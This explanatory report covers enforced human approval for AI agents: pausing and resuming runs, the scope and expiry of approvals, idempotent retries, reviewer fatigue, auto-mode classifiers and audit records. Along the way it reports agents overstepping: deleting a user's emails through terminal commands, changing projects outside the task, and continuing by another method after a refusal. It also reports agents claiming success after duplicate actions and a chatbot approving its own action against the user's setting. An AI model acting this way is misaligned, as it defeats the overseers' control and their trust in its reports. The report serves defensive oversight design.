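An enforced approval would have stopped the deletions in Yue's case, whether the cause was compaction, a leftover "be proactive" instruction or a model that did not follow instructions in its context. The check would have had to cover every way the agent could reach the mailbox, not just a dedicated delete tool, because the agent deleted the emails by running commands in a terminal.

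## How a run is paused for approval and how an approval is used up

When code enforces an approval, the run stops before the action takes place, regardless of what the model's context contains or has lost. The code has to detect that the action needs a person's approval, save the proposal, notify the approver, wait, match the reply to the request and then carry out what the person approved. The shop's $500 refund can go wrong at any of these steps.

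### From the proposal to the decision

In the OpenAI Agents SDK, a developer can require approval for every call to a tool or write a function that decides by examining the call's arguments. The Python edition of OpenAI's *Human-in-the-loop* has an example that holds an email for review if its subject contains "refund". An email with the subject "Your money back" would go out unreviewed, so the shop should base its rule on the amount in the payment call.

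A rule can also combine several factors. Pan and Hou (2026), in *Agent-First Tool APIs*, describe a business system in which each of 85 tools has a risk level from 0 (low) to 3 (critical). The system adjusts the level to the circumstances and asks a person for approval if the adjusted level is 2 or more. A refund tool rated 2 would gain a level because nobody can undo the payment, then lose two because it affects only one customer and one store. That leaves it at 1, so the shop would pay the refund without asking anyone, whatever the amount. Developers can also mark a tool as needing approval, which would be the better choice here.

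Once the rule applies, the framework saves the proposed call instead of running it. OpenAI's SDK puts the call in the run state, which the application can store in a database. In LangGraph, the developer's code calls `interrupt()`, and LangGraph saves a checkpoint. Pan and Hou's system also saves what the model's descriptions referred to, such as the exact store meant by "downtown branch", so the phrase can't refer to a different store by the time someone approves the call.

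Both frameworks return the question to the application, which has to email it to the manager or show it on a page. OpenAI's example displays the agent's name, the tool's name and the arguments. For the refund, the arguments are an order number and an amount. The manager sees no photos of the broken machine unless the developer adds them.

LangGraph then waits indefinitely, according to LangChain. The agent in Temporal's *Human-in-the-loop AI agent* times out after five minutes by default. Cloudflare lists typical waits from minutes to years for its own approval methods. Five minutes is too short if the manager is away for three days, but if a request stays open for a year, a stray click could pay a customer whose complaint the shop settled months ago. For cybersecurity work, OpenAI recommends blocking the action if the review times out, and that suits refunds too.

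The manager can usually approve or reject, and *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) notes that LangChain also lets the approver edit the arguments. The system must then match the answer to the right request. Temporal's example accepts a decision only if its request ID matches the pending one. LangGraph matches answers to the pauses within a node by their order, so developers must not reorder the pauses. It also doesn't check the form of an answer unless the developer specifies one. If the application sends the text "no" and the code only tests whether the answer counts as true, the shop pays the $500, because Python treats any nonempty text as true.

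### What runs after the manager says yes

LangGraph restarts the paused node from its first line, not from the line where it stopped. This time the `interrupt()` call returns the manager's answer instead of pausing. The code before the call runs again, so LangChain advises putting side effects after it.

A model call before the pause is risky too. When the node runs again, the model might propose $550 instead of $500, and because LangGraph matches the answer by position, not content, the manager's approval would apply to the new amount. Developers can avoid this by generating the proposal in one node and requesting approval in the next, since the checkpoint preserves the first node's result.

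OpenAI's SDK has some protection against this. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*, found that version 0.23.1 ties each decision to the call's ID and a fingerprint of its arguments, so an approval for $500 wouldn't match a call for $550.

If the shop records approvals in a separate accounts system, LangChain recommends treating the answer that resumes the run only as a sign that someone has come back. The code should then look up the actual decision in that system.

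### One call, a kind of call, a plan or a session

Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, distinguish a grant from an approval. A grant gives an agent part of a user's authority under stated conditions. An approval is a person's explicit confirmation, which either permits one sensitive operation or extends the grant. How far it extends the grant depends on what the person confirmed:

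| What the manager approves | In the shop | What the agent can do without asking again |
|---|---|---|
| One call | "Refund $500 on order 4417 to the original card" | Make that payment |
| A kind of call | "Always allow the refund tool" | Refund any amount to anyone |
| A plan | "Refund these 12 customers the amounts listed" | Make the 12 listed payments |
| A session | "Carry on without me until six o'clock" | Use all its tools until then |

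Most of the 15 systems in *Reframing LLM Agent Security* request approval for one command or call at a time. OpenAI's SDK does the same by default, but the application can also record an "always approve" decision, which covers the same tool for the rest of the run. According to the JavaScript edition of OpenAI's *Human-in-the-loop*, this decision is saved with the run state, so it survives a restart. This carries little risk in a ten-minute chat, but if an agent handles refunds in one run for three weeks, choosing "always approve" for a $20 refund in the first week also permits a $5,000 refund in the third.

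*When Consent Outlives Context* (2026) describes a way to test which actions a stored permission covers. The researchers keep the permission fixed, change one attribute of the action at a time and see whether the agent has to ask again. Before deploying its agent, a shop could approve one test refund and then try others that differ only in the amount, the customer or the card.

Zhou and Zhang favor reusing an approval while new calls stay within its scope, and grouping related operations into one request, because repeated questions take up people's time. This works well for a plan, provided the agents working on it share one count of how much of the approval they have used. In one of their examples, a user authorizes the purchase of one item. The agent delegates to two purchasing agents, each with permission to buy one, and together they buy two.

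### What an approval should specify

*Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) proposes a tamper-protected record that states who may act, on what, with which arguments and for how long. For the refund, an approval needs at least these details:

| Detail | What can happen without it |
|---|---|
| The person who approved | Someone with no authority over refunds says yes |
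| The exact action and arguments | A yes to $500 also covers $5,000 or another card |
| The resource, as it was at the time | The shop pays although the bank has already reversed the charge |
| An expiry time | A click months later still sends money |
| The number of uses | One yes pays the customer twice |

In the simplest examples from LangChain and OpenAI, the decision is a yes with no name attached. The application itself has to verify who the manager is and save the name.

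Vendors' security notices describe flaws that let an agent do something other than the exact action a person approved. Santos-Grueiro collected 17 notices of flaws, since fixed, in OpenClaw, Cursor and Claude Code. In 12 cases, the product went beyond the approval's scope even though nothing had changed since the person approved. In one of these, Cursor showed a command without its hidden arguments. In the other five, an approval remained valid after a change that should have ended it. For example, OpenClaw ran an approved script after someone had rewritten it. Thirteen of the 17 notices concern OpenClaw, so they are little guide to how often other products have such flaws.

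An approval can also become outdated without anyone withdrawing it. In a test from *Consumer-Time Validity in Stateful AI Runtimes* (2026), one session read a file and queued a change for approval. Another session then saved a newer version. When approval for the queued change arrived, the software checked the user, the file path and the type of operation. All three checks passed, so it overwrote the newer version.

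Tying approvals to the state of a resource can also block harmless changes, however. In Santos-Grueiro's tests, which tied each approval to the version number of a whole support ticket, the software refused several such changes because someone had edited an unrelated field. If the shop did this with orders, a colleague who added a note about the delivery would cancel the manager's approval. It would be better to compare only the facts the manager relied on, such as the price and whether the customer has already been refunded.

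### Approved on Monday, resumed on Wednesday

Suppose the manager approves the refund on Monday, but the payment service is down and the agent can't resume until Wednesday. On Tuesday the shop revokes the manager's authority to approve refunds.

The shop decides whether Monday's approval still counts. If the manager has only moved to another department, honoring earlier decisions seems reasonable. If the shop suspects the manager of approving refunds for friends, it will want to stop every payment still pending. Either way, the code has to check on Wednesday whether the approval is still valid.

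Santos-Grueiro found that, by default, LangGraph keeps an answered approval with no expiry date and no way to withdraw it, and LangChain's approval component runs the approved call without rereading the approval or any outside state. Santos-Grueiro had five models request changes to support tickets and, while the run was paused, altered a fact that the permission depended on. LangChain carried out all 28 requested changes without valid authority. With an added check before the tool and another in the ticket service, none of the 28 went through.

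A version number is enough to detect the manager's loss of authority. In the design from *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, the number goes up whenever authority changes, and each approval includes the number that was current when it was issued. If Monday's approval has version 7 and Tuesday's change raises the number to 8, the system blocks Wednesday's payment. According to *Testing Agentic Service Systems* (2026), the system should refuse an action if someone has withdrawn permission for it, hold it until a deadline if required evidence may still arrive, and request a new approval if someone else can give one. The customer still has a broken coffee machine, so the agent should ask the new manager for approval.

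The shop can also withdraw authority between the check and the payment. If the code checks at noon and the shop withdraws the authority half a second later, a payment one second after noon is unauthorized. Santos-Grueiro's remedy is to check in the same indivisible operation that makes the change, which works when one service holds both the approvals and the money. When different services hold them, the approval service can issue a reservation that covers one exact payment, works only once and expires after a short time. Withdrawing the approval doesn't cancel a reservation already issued, so a shorter lifetime is safer. An outside payment company would have to support such reservations. Most shops will probably have to check in their own payment tool just before sending and accept a brief gap.

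Telling the agent about the change helps, but not reliably. In another of Santos-Grueiro's tests, the instructions allowed a change only while approval and its conditions still held, and something then changed during the run. Each model did 36 such runs under each of three conditions. The table shows how many of the 36 ended with an unauthorized change:

| Model | No signal | A notice about the change | A tool for checking the status |
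|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 | 1 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 | 0 | 22 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 | 10 | 32 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26 | 15 | 26 |

GPT-5.6 Sol used the status tool in 34 of 36 runs after the change, while the other three used it in at most a third of runs. A notice also cannot help if it arrives while a LangChain run is paused, because the approved call executes before the model gets another turn.

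### When the agent asks for the same thing again

Now suppose the approval is valid, the shop pays, and the confirmation gets lost. Xu, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Single-Use Tokens*, measured how often agents then propose an equivalent action again. They used agents from three model families, 282 high-risk actions such as payments and messages, four kinds of uncertain outcome and three repetitions of each combination. That gave 10,152 runs, and agents repeated the proposal in 39.8% of them:

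| Uncertain outcome | Share of runs with a repeated proposal |
|---|---|
| The confirmation got lost | 58% |
| The call timed out | 46% |
| The result was ambiguous | 31% |
| The agent delegated the work or restarted | 24% |

These are proposals, not double payments. In Li's experiments, frontier models rarely duplicated an action after a lost reply, because they checked first. But a repeated proposal is a new tool call with a new ID, so in OpenAI's SDK the manager would see the same question again and might assume that the first click hadn't registered. If "always approve" were turned on, no one would be asked.

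A common safeguard is a single-use token, a code that permits one execution. It doesn't help here, because the agent's second request can get a second token. In Xu and colleagues' tests, a system that tracked only which tokens had been used issued a new one for every repeated proposal. Their own design, CapLease, instead keeps a ledger of what each approval permits and how much of it remains:

1. **Issued.** When the manager approves, the ledger stores one record for this action and this confirmation. If the agent asks again under the same confirmation, it gets the same record back, not a new permission.
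2. **Prepared.** Just before sending the payment, the harness changes the record from issued to prepared in a single database operation. If several processes try at once, only one succeeds. The ledger also creates an idempotency key that stays the same for every attempt.
3. **Committed.** The payment service returns a receipt with the same key, and the ledger marks the approval as used.

The shop can withdraw the approval only while its recorded status is "issued". In the Monday case, a withdrawal on Tuesday would work, because the harness hadn't yet prepared the payment.

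If the process crashes after preparing the payment, the ledger can't show whether the customer got the money, because the ledger and the payment service don't share a database. The harness therefore sends the request again with the same key, which is safe only if the payment service honors it. Xu and colleagues killed and restarted the process in 12,000 tests and found no duplicate actions when the service honored the key. Duplicates did appear with a service that ignored it.

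*Beyond Approved Actions* (2026) describes a stricter design that uses up the approval before the action starts, so a retry can't reuse it. This prevents a second payment, but if the crash happened before the money moved, the customer doesn't receive it until someone steps in.

CapLease also has to recognize when two requests are equivalent. In a test of 324 equivalent pairs, simple matching missed 13.9%, and rules written for each tool reduced this to 0.9%. Zhou and Zhang point out that an agent may also split a request or switch to another tool after a timeout. Two refunds of $250 wouldn't match the approved $500, so they should need a new approval, and the manager would have to realize that they replace the original refund. The confirmation also needs a stable ID, because if a double click creates two confirmations, the ledger will allow two payments.

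### Retrying after the permission has gone

In the hardest case, the payment's outcome is unknown and the person who started it has since lost permission. Marla and Bhatnagar (2026) tested four policies for this case in *Permission to Retry*, using one simulated refund. They combined 14 sequences of events, such as a lost reply or a withdrawn permission, with three kinds of payment service. One service recognizes repeated keys for a limited time, one only allows lookups of past payments, and one does neither. They ran every combination under each policy on both LangGraph and Temporal, which gave 336 histories, 42 for each policy on each framework.

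A history passed if the program followed the rules on permissions and duplicates and reported the outcome truthfully. It could therefore pass by paying once, by correctly refusing, or by admitting that the outcome was unknown. The results were the same on both frameworks:

| Policy after an interruption | Passed (of 42) | Paid once, confirmed | Correctly refused | Left unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
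| Resend with a new key, relying on the old permission | 30 | 15 | 15 | 0 |
| Check the permission, then resend with a new key | 36 | 15 | 15 | 6 |
| Resend with the original key | 31 | 16 | 15 | 0 |
| Look up the earlier payment and never resend | 42 | 21 | 15 | 6 |

Relying on the old permission led to 12 duplicate refunds. Checking the permission first prevented half of them, but the other six happened while it was still valid, because a valid permission doesn't show that the first payment failed. Reusing the original key led to nine duplicates where the service didn't recognize keys or had already discarded this one. It also sent six refunds again after the permission was no longer valid.

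Marla and Bhatnagar count any resend without current permission as a violation, whereas CapLease allows a resend once the payment is prepared. Resending a request with the same key changes nothing if the first request succeeded, but if the first never arrived, the resend makes a new payment after the shop has withdrawn its permission. A shop that withdrew permission because it suspects fraud would want Marla and Bhatnagar's rule, while one that withdrew it because a manager changed jobs might prefer to complete the payments it had already prepared.

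The lookup policy does better because reading a past payment needs less authority than making one. In the study, permission to look things up outlasted permission to pay, so the program could confirm an earlier refund without sending another.

The policy still left six outcomes unknown on each framework. In three, the payment service had no way to look up a payment, and no confirmation had reached the program. In the other three, the lookup found nothing, but the original request was still on its way and went through later. Reporting failure would have been false, and resending could have paid the customer twice, so the policy kept the $500 reserved and marked the result as unknown. If the program had saved a confirmation before the interruption, it could finish even when the service had no lookup.

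The perfect score comes from a narrow test. Marla and Bhatnagar work at Arya.ai, which develops an AI platform for businesses. Their project supplied the policies, the simulated payment services and the program that judged the results. The proposals and approvals were scripted, with no language model involved. The matching results on LangGraph and Temporal don't show that the two are equally safe, because both ran the same application code and the tests didn't crash either one in the middle of a database write. When Khan's tests killed LangGraph between writes to storage, it repeated completed work.

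The listed sequences also omit a request that is lost before it reaches the payment service. The lookup policy never resends, so that customer would wait for the $500 until an employee asked the payment company what had happened.

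## How well human reviewers catch dangerous actions

An approval system can ensure that an agent does only what a person approved, but it can't stop the manager from approving a payment the shop should have refused. Several studies from 2026 measured how often people notice bad requests, and in the largest study, participants missed most of them.

### One dangerous command per session

Claude Code used to ask its user for permission before running most commands. In August 2026, Anthropic began making auto mode the default. In this mode, a second model, a classifier, decides whether an action can run. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), new sessions in a terminal or the VS Code editor now start in auto mode on every plan.

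Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes the main experiment behind the change. Through a research vendor, the company hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not which behavior mattered. They worked in a prepared environment, not on their own projects. Once in each session, the text of an ordinary permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, which never ran, and the vendor recorded the tester's answer.

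The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. The classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic's figures imply this breakdown:

| | Classifier blocked it | Classifier allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

If both the tester and the classifier had reviewed every command, they would have stopped 943, only six more than the classifier alone. The testers caught only about 5% of the commands the classifier missed.

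Testers also got worse as sessions went on. They refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session and about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts. The classifier's rate stayed flat. Such a decline is typical of approval fatigue, in which people stop reading questions after seeing many similar ones. Fatigue can't be the whole explanation, though, because even early in a session the testers approved about five out of six dangerous commands.

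The study has some weaknesses. Anthropic was testing its own product. The testers had nothing to lose if a command destroyed the files, so they may have been less careful than people are with their own work. But they also knew they were being evaluated, which might have made them more careful than usual. The 89% is also hard to judge without a false alarm rate, since a classifier that blocked everything would have scored 100%. Anthropic doesn't give one for this experiment, but in an earlier internal test the classifier blocked only 0.4% of ordinary actions.

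The most direct criticism is the programmer Simon Willison's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Willison accepts that confirmation fatigue is real and that auto mode is better than constant questions. But 11% of the dangerous commands still got through, and Willison wants independent confirmation of Anthropic's results, especially for attacks that hide instructions in content the agent reads. Anthropic commissioned one outside test of such attacks, in which none of 720 attempts succeeded against its newest models in auto mode.

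The testers' lack of involvement can't easily explain a difference as large as 75 percentage points. The 13.6% figure itself is less reliable as an estimate of how often developers catch dangerous commands in their own projects.

### Approvals in daily use

Anthropic reports that people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts in ordinary use. A perfect reviewer would do the same if 97% of the requests were harmless, so the rate doesn't prove carelessness. A quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips permission checks, and 62% of users have either used that mode or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands.

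The same users reject 39% of the plans that Claude proposes before it starts work, so they evidently read some of the questions they are asked. A plan is easier to judge than a single command because users can compare it with what they wanted. However, many rejections probably concern the approach rather than danger, so the 39% doesn't measure how often users catch dangerous actions.

Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, using only accounts that had agreed to share their data. A model graded the harm in each session from 0 to 10, where 7 meant damage such as deleting rows from a production database. Harm of 7 or above that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

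These percentages depend on how many harmless sessions the safety systems flag. Suppose each mode had the same number of sessions, and 63 in each caused serious harm. If the systems flagged 1,000 manual sessions and 2,600 auto mode sessions, the rates would be 6.3% and 2.4% even though the modes were equally harmful. Anthropic doesn't say what share of all sessions it flagged in each mode. Users also chose their own mode, and those who prefer to approve by hand may work on riskier systems. The comparison is consistent with the experiment but would be weak evidence on its own.

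Research from outside Anthropic also suggests that reviewers' attention declines. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code from AI agents on GitHub in 2025, in 11,429 reviews. The approval rate rose from 30.1% in the earlier half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the later half. Comments on particular lines of code fell by 22% between the first and last tenth of their reviews. Over the same months, approvals of code written by people in the same projects went down, so the reviewers hadn't simply become more lenient. But the agents' code may have improved. The study didn't measure its quality, and better code would also attract fewer comments.

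Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners for *Let the Agent Do It?* and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered questions about permissions. Of those 107, 47.7% said they read an agent's permission requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them, and 20.6% said they approve them by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee said the requests had started to look alike and "after that, I stopped caring". The participants were volunteers reporting their own behavior, so the true share of careful readers is probably lower.

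Reviewers pay more attention to some requests than to others. In the survey, 76.6% of respondents said they look more closely at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and 63.6% said they do so when a request is unexpected. Respondents also care whether they can undo an action, and Salerno and colleagues recommend that prompts show this. They also warn against treating a long series of approvals as a preference, since the person may only have been tired or in a hurry.

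### What the reviewer sees

Reviewers cannot judge some requests from the approval prompt alone. Suppose a user tells an agent to send an outside auditor "summary totals only". Several steps later, the agent asks to send the auditor a file. The tool and recipient are both permitted, but the file contains full invoice rows. A reviewer can discover this only from the earlier steps.

Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, tested whether a better screen helps with cases like this. They divided 80 unpaid volunteers among four interfaces and gave each person 12 requests, half of which broke the user's instructions. The interfaces showed progressively more:

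| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 s |
| The exact arguments as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 s |
| Arguments, the user's original instruction and a full log in time order | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 s |
| The same facts, organized around the consequence of the action | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 s |

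The last version linked the earlier steps to the pending one in a single statement without a verdict, for instance that the attachment came from raw invoice rows.

Most of the improvement came from showing more evidence. Organizing the facts in the complete log lowered unsafe approvals by 7.9 percentage points after adjustment, but this effect is statistically uncertain, with a 95% interval from a 19.7-point reduction to a 3.8-point increase. When violations passed through several intermediate files, people approved 7 of 30 with each version. Hossain and colleagues hadn't preregistered their analysis, and with 20 people per interface, all the estimated differences are imprecise.

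With better evidence, reviewers also refused slightly more legitimate requests and took about twice as long as with the short description. At 33 seconds each, 50 prompts take 28 minutes instead of 14. A reviewer who faces that many in a session is unlikely to keep spending that long on each one.

Even with the worst interface, these volunteers refused 45% of unsafe requests, compared with 13.6% in Anthropic's study. The tasks were different, so the two numbers aren't directly comparable. But half of the volunteers' requests were unsafe, while Anthropic's testers saw one dangerous command among many ordinary ones. People who see a bad request every minute have more reason to keep looking than a manager who sees one bad refund a month, so this experiment probably overestimates how well such a manager would do.

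### Rules that users write themselves

Users could also make their decisions in advance, when they aren't in the middle of something else. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested this in a preregistered study of 113 people who don't work in software. Each supervised a simulated assistant through the same day of 18 actions. Eleven were necessary for the assigned tasks, and seven were overreach: actions beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading the user's bank transactions to help with a travel budget.

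One group approved or denied every action. For a second group, a model let some actions through and referred the rest to the user. The third group first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something and reading private information.

| | Approve every action | Model screens first | Own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
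| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Overreach approved when a prompt appeared | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |
| Total time, including writing rules | 142 s | 120 s | 129 s |

The people who wrote their own rules blocked the least overreach. After adjustment, their rate was 20.1 percentage points lower than in the group asked to approve or block each action (95% interval 8.1 to 32.1 points). Their difference from the group with the screening model was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

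Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they had to decide later, when they tended to approve the action. Of the 148 overreach actions that went ahead in this group, people approved 133 and the rules allowed 15 automatically. In the private information category, "never" would have stopped every overreach action without blocking anything necessary, but only 10 of 35 people chose it. They couldn't know its effect in advance, and it is hard to commit to a rule for a whole category when some future case might be legitimate.

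It isn't clear why this group approved more when prompted. Writing rules may have made them feel that they had already dealt with the risk, but Yan didn't test this. The prompts also differed between groups, because people with "never" or "allow" rules weren't asked about the actions those rules covered. Overreach also isn't always harmful, and nearly everyone approved a phone call to the airport to confirm a flight. Without that action, approval rates at prompts fall to about 32% for the group asked about every action and 61% for the group with rules, so the group with rules still approved more.

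Participants in all three groups reported a strong sense of control, so a shop can't judge its approval process by asking the manager whether it feels safe.

The study lasted about 11 minutes and put no real money at risk. It also tested only four broad categories. A more specific rule, such as "allow refunds up to $50 to the original card", might settle far more cases than "ask before spending".

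### Alternatives to asking about every action

The simplest response to reviewer fatigue is to ask for approval less often. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) compares a system that refers five actions a day to a person with one that refers five hundred. In the second, routine requests use up the attention the person needs to catch a dangerous one. But it is hard to decide which five to refer. When reviewers in the same study labeled 125 agent actions by risk, they agreed only moderately (a kappa of 0.52, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Fewer prompts also may not make people more critical. In Yan's experiment, the screening model cut the prompts from 18 to 10, seven of which were overreach. People still approved 46% of the overreach, no better than the group that saw all 18 prompts, though 18 may be too few for fatigue to matter.

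A person can also approve a plan once and let the agent carry it out. This replaces dozens of decisions with one, and the 39% rejection rate suggests that people think about plans. But these studies didn't measure whether people spot a dangerous step in a plan, and a plan can't list commands that the agent comes up with later. One of Salerno and colleagues' interviewees gave an agent access to a whole workspace to change one project, and it also changed others, which was outside the task but within its permissions.

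Anthropic chose to screen actions automatically, using a classifier that *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes as having two stages. The first is a fast yes-or-no filter that leans toward blocking. If the filter flags an action, the model examines it again and reasons before deciding. The classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls but not the agent's explanations, which could lead it to approve something it shouldn't. In a test on 52 real actions that had gone beyond what an employee wanted, the classifier missed 17%. With so few cases, the true miss rate could be from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it.

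Independent tests have produced worse results on harder cases. *Measuring the Permission Gate* used requests that deliberately left the scope of the task unclear and found a miss rate well above 17%, partly because edits to project files don't go through the classifier. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used tasks in which an ordinary-looking command runs a program in the project that deletes or overwrites a file. With auto mode, 62.7% of these tasks ended in harm, compared with 71.6% with no approval at all. The researchers used GLM-5.3-Flash as the agent and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna as the classifier, not Anthropic's models, so this isn't the miss rate of the product as sold. But neither a classifier nor a person can determine what the program will do from the command alone.

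A model may judge the same request differently on different occasions, whereas a $500 limit in the payment tool applies the same way every time. Willison has argued that this inconsistency makes AI-based defenses against injected instructions unconvincing, in a remark quoted in Resilient Cyber's *the human in the loop illusion*. In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) examined five commercial agents and found that users often had to choose between constant prompts and an automatic reviewer that they could barely see or control. In their tests, the Claude chatbot sometimes approved an action itself even though the user had selected "Needs approval".

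Auto mode bans some actions outright, including sending code or secrets to outside parties, and organizations can add their own rules. A user who wants to take a banned action has to leave auto mode or run the command personally. This takes the decision away from a tired reviewer, but the classifier still has to recognize the action, and a strict ban pushes people with a legitimate need into a mode with less protection. A ban also may not stop the agent from reaching the same result another way. After a second interviewee in Salerno and colleagues' study refused several requests, the agent stopped asking and continued by a different method. The interviewee couldn't tell whether the new method complied with the earlier refusals.

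The last option is a sandbox, an isolated environment in which the agent can work freely because it can't reach anything valuable. Willison prefers this kind of limit to any reviewer, human or automatic. Anthropic objects that someone has to configure the sandbox for each new capability, and that any task that needs the network or the host computer breaks the isolation. The refund agent is an extreme case because it can't pay anybody from inside a sandbox.

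A sandbox can also help with approval. Caper, a system by Wu and colleagues, first runs a command in an isolated container with no network. It records what changed, and a model compares the changes with the user's request, then keeps them or restores the earlier state. Only 7.8% of the tasks with hidden effects ended in harm, and Caper blocked 1.0% of otherwise identical tasks in which the program was harmless. Without the record of effects, the same model blocked 61.8% of the harmless tasks. This approach works for files but not for emails or payments, which have to be approved before they are sent.

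### Where a person should still decide

These results are a reason not to ask people about everything, but some decisions depend on facts that no model has. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* argues that a better model can't resolve an ambiguity if the missing information exists only in the user's head. For example, the manager may remember that the customer phoned yesterday and accepted a replacement coffee machine. If nobody wrote that down, the agent and the classifier will both treat the refund as fine. The paper supports its argument by claiming that no product relies on a model alone to judge whether an action is safe, but Claude Code now does so by default.

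Anthropic recommends that people personally review Claude's actions when they involve high-stakes changes to production systems. In its earlier post, it described auto mode as "not a drop-in replacement for careful human review" on such systems. Wu and colleagues say much the same about Caper. The advice makes sense because missed errors do the most harm on these systems, and because developers report paying more attention to consequential requests. Reviewers also have more time to examine each request when there are few of them.

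If the shop's agent handles 300 refund requests and 12 are for more than $200, a manager who spends 33 seconds on each of those 12 can review them in less than seven minutes. Reviewing all 300 at that pace would take about two and three-quarter hours. For the 12, the screen can show the photos, the original price, any earlier refunds and the rule that applies. Code can enforce a fixed limit on the rest.

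None of the studies tested exactly this arrangement, with rare requests, serious consequences and good evidence on the screen. Early in Anthropic's sessions, fresh reviewers with ordinary prompts caught only 17% of dangerous commands, so reducing the number of prompts won't be enough unless the prompts also improve. Yu and colleagues suggest rotating reviewers and having someone else check long runs of approvals. The shop could also measure its own catch rate roughly as Anthropic did, by occasionally sending the manager a test refund that breaks the rules and can't pay out.

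## What an execution record contains and how it is protected

No one can check the manager's Thursday review in March unless the harness recorded what the manager saw and approved. The agent's closing message is a poor substitute, since agents in Li's tests usually reported success after duplicating an action. Agents already produce many logs, but most serve other purposes.

### Traces, event histories and evidence

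A debugging trace can help a developer find out why a run failed or took too long even if it has gaps. Many tracing systems keep only a sample of runs to save money. *No Decision Without a Record* (Shaw, 2026) cites Open Policy Agent, a program that checks requests against rules. It holds its decision logs in memory and drops the oldest when the memory fills. Losing a few entries hardly matters to someone looking for slow database queries.

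An event history, such as Temporal's, exists so that a run can restart. It has to contain every result that replay needs, in order, so it usually has fewer gaps than a trace. But replay needs only the answer "approved", so the history may not include the manager's name or the photos on the manager's screen. The shop may also delete the history soon after the run ends.

A record used as evidence is for people who weren't there and may not trust the shop, such as an auditor or the customer's bank. It needs details that debugging and recovery don't, and protection against later changes. *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) points out that ordinary tracing tools assume that one cooperative company both writes and reads the log, and that the company can change it afterwards.

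The entries in an execution record can serve more than one purpose. For instance, Shah and Kathrotia suggest sending evidence through existing tracing software. An organization that does this has to turn off sampling for those entries, or the software may discard the record of a refund that someone later needs to check.

### Spans for AI agents

A trace consists of spans. Each span describes one operation, with a name, a start time, an end time and a set of named values called attributes. A span can also point to a parent span, so the spans from one run form a tree. For the refund, the tree might look like this:

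```
invoke_agent Triage Agent
    chat (model name)
    execute_tool look_up_order
invoke_agent Refund Agent
    chat (model name)
    execute_tool refund
```

The names follow the conventions of OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that sets standards for monitoring data. Its *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* requires every agent span to include the type of operation and the model's provider. Other attributes, such as the agent's name and version and the conversation's ID, are required only if available. Messages, system instructions and tool definitions are opt-in, and OpenTelemetry warns that messages are likely to contain personal data. A standard trace could therefore show that the refund agent ran for four seconds and used 2,000 tokens, but not what the customer wrote.

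The OpenTelemetry conventions for generative AI are still changing. *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (Wang, 2026) reports that the project moved them to a separate repository in June and had not officially released them as of August 21. They now also cover planning steps and whole workflows. Two programs can both produce valid OpenTelemetry data while using different attribute names, so a team that wants to search its traces next year should record which version of the conventions each agent used.

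Shared names make traces easier to compare, but they don't add missing information. Shah and Kathrotia list several things the standard spans omit, including whether a piece of text came from a trusted source, which instructions a compaction dropped and how many times the agent has used an approval. Developers can add their own attributes, but other companies' software won't be able to interpret them.

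### The entry for the refund

Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Agents*, start from what an auditor has to find out: what happened, in what context, whether it followed the rules, who was responsible and whether the evidence is trustworthy. The Agent Flight Recorder stores eight groups of fields for each action, which cover most of this. With a few details from Shah and Kathrotia, the entry for the coffee machine could be:

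| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Position | Run 812, step 9, Thursday 09:15:04; digest of the previous entry |
| Intent | The model requested a refund of $500 on order 4417 to the original card |
| Policy check | "Refunds over $200 need a manager", version 12; result: ask a person |
| Human approval | Manager's ID and signature; the screen the manager saw; approved Thursday 09:14; approval A-83, use 1 of 1 |
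| Execution | The exact request sent to the payment service, with the key `refund-order-4417` |
| Effects | The payment service's confirmation number; $500 paid |
| Context | Digests of the customer's email, the order record and the photos, with the source of each; live system, not a test |
| Code | Versions of the harness and the refund tool |
| Delegation | Task received from the triage agent; link to that agent's entry |

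The approval and delegation fields show who allowed the payment, the context field shows what led to it, and the effects field shows what changed. A difference between the intent and execution fields reveals a fault. If the model's output specified a $500 payment and the payment service received a request for $550, the harness or the tool changed the amount.

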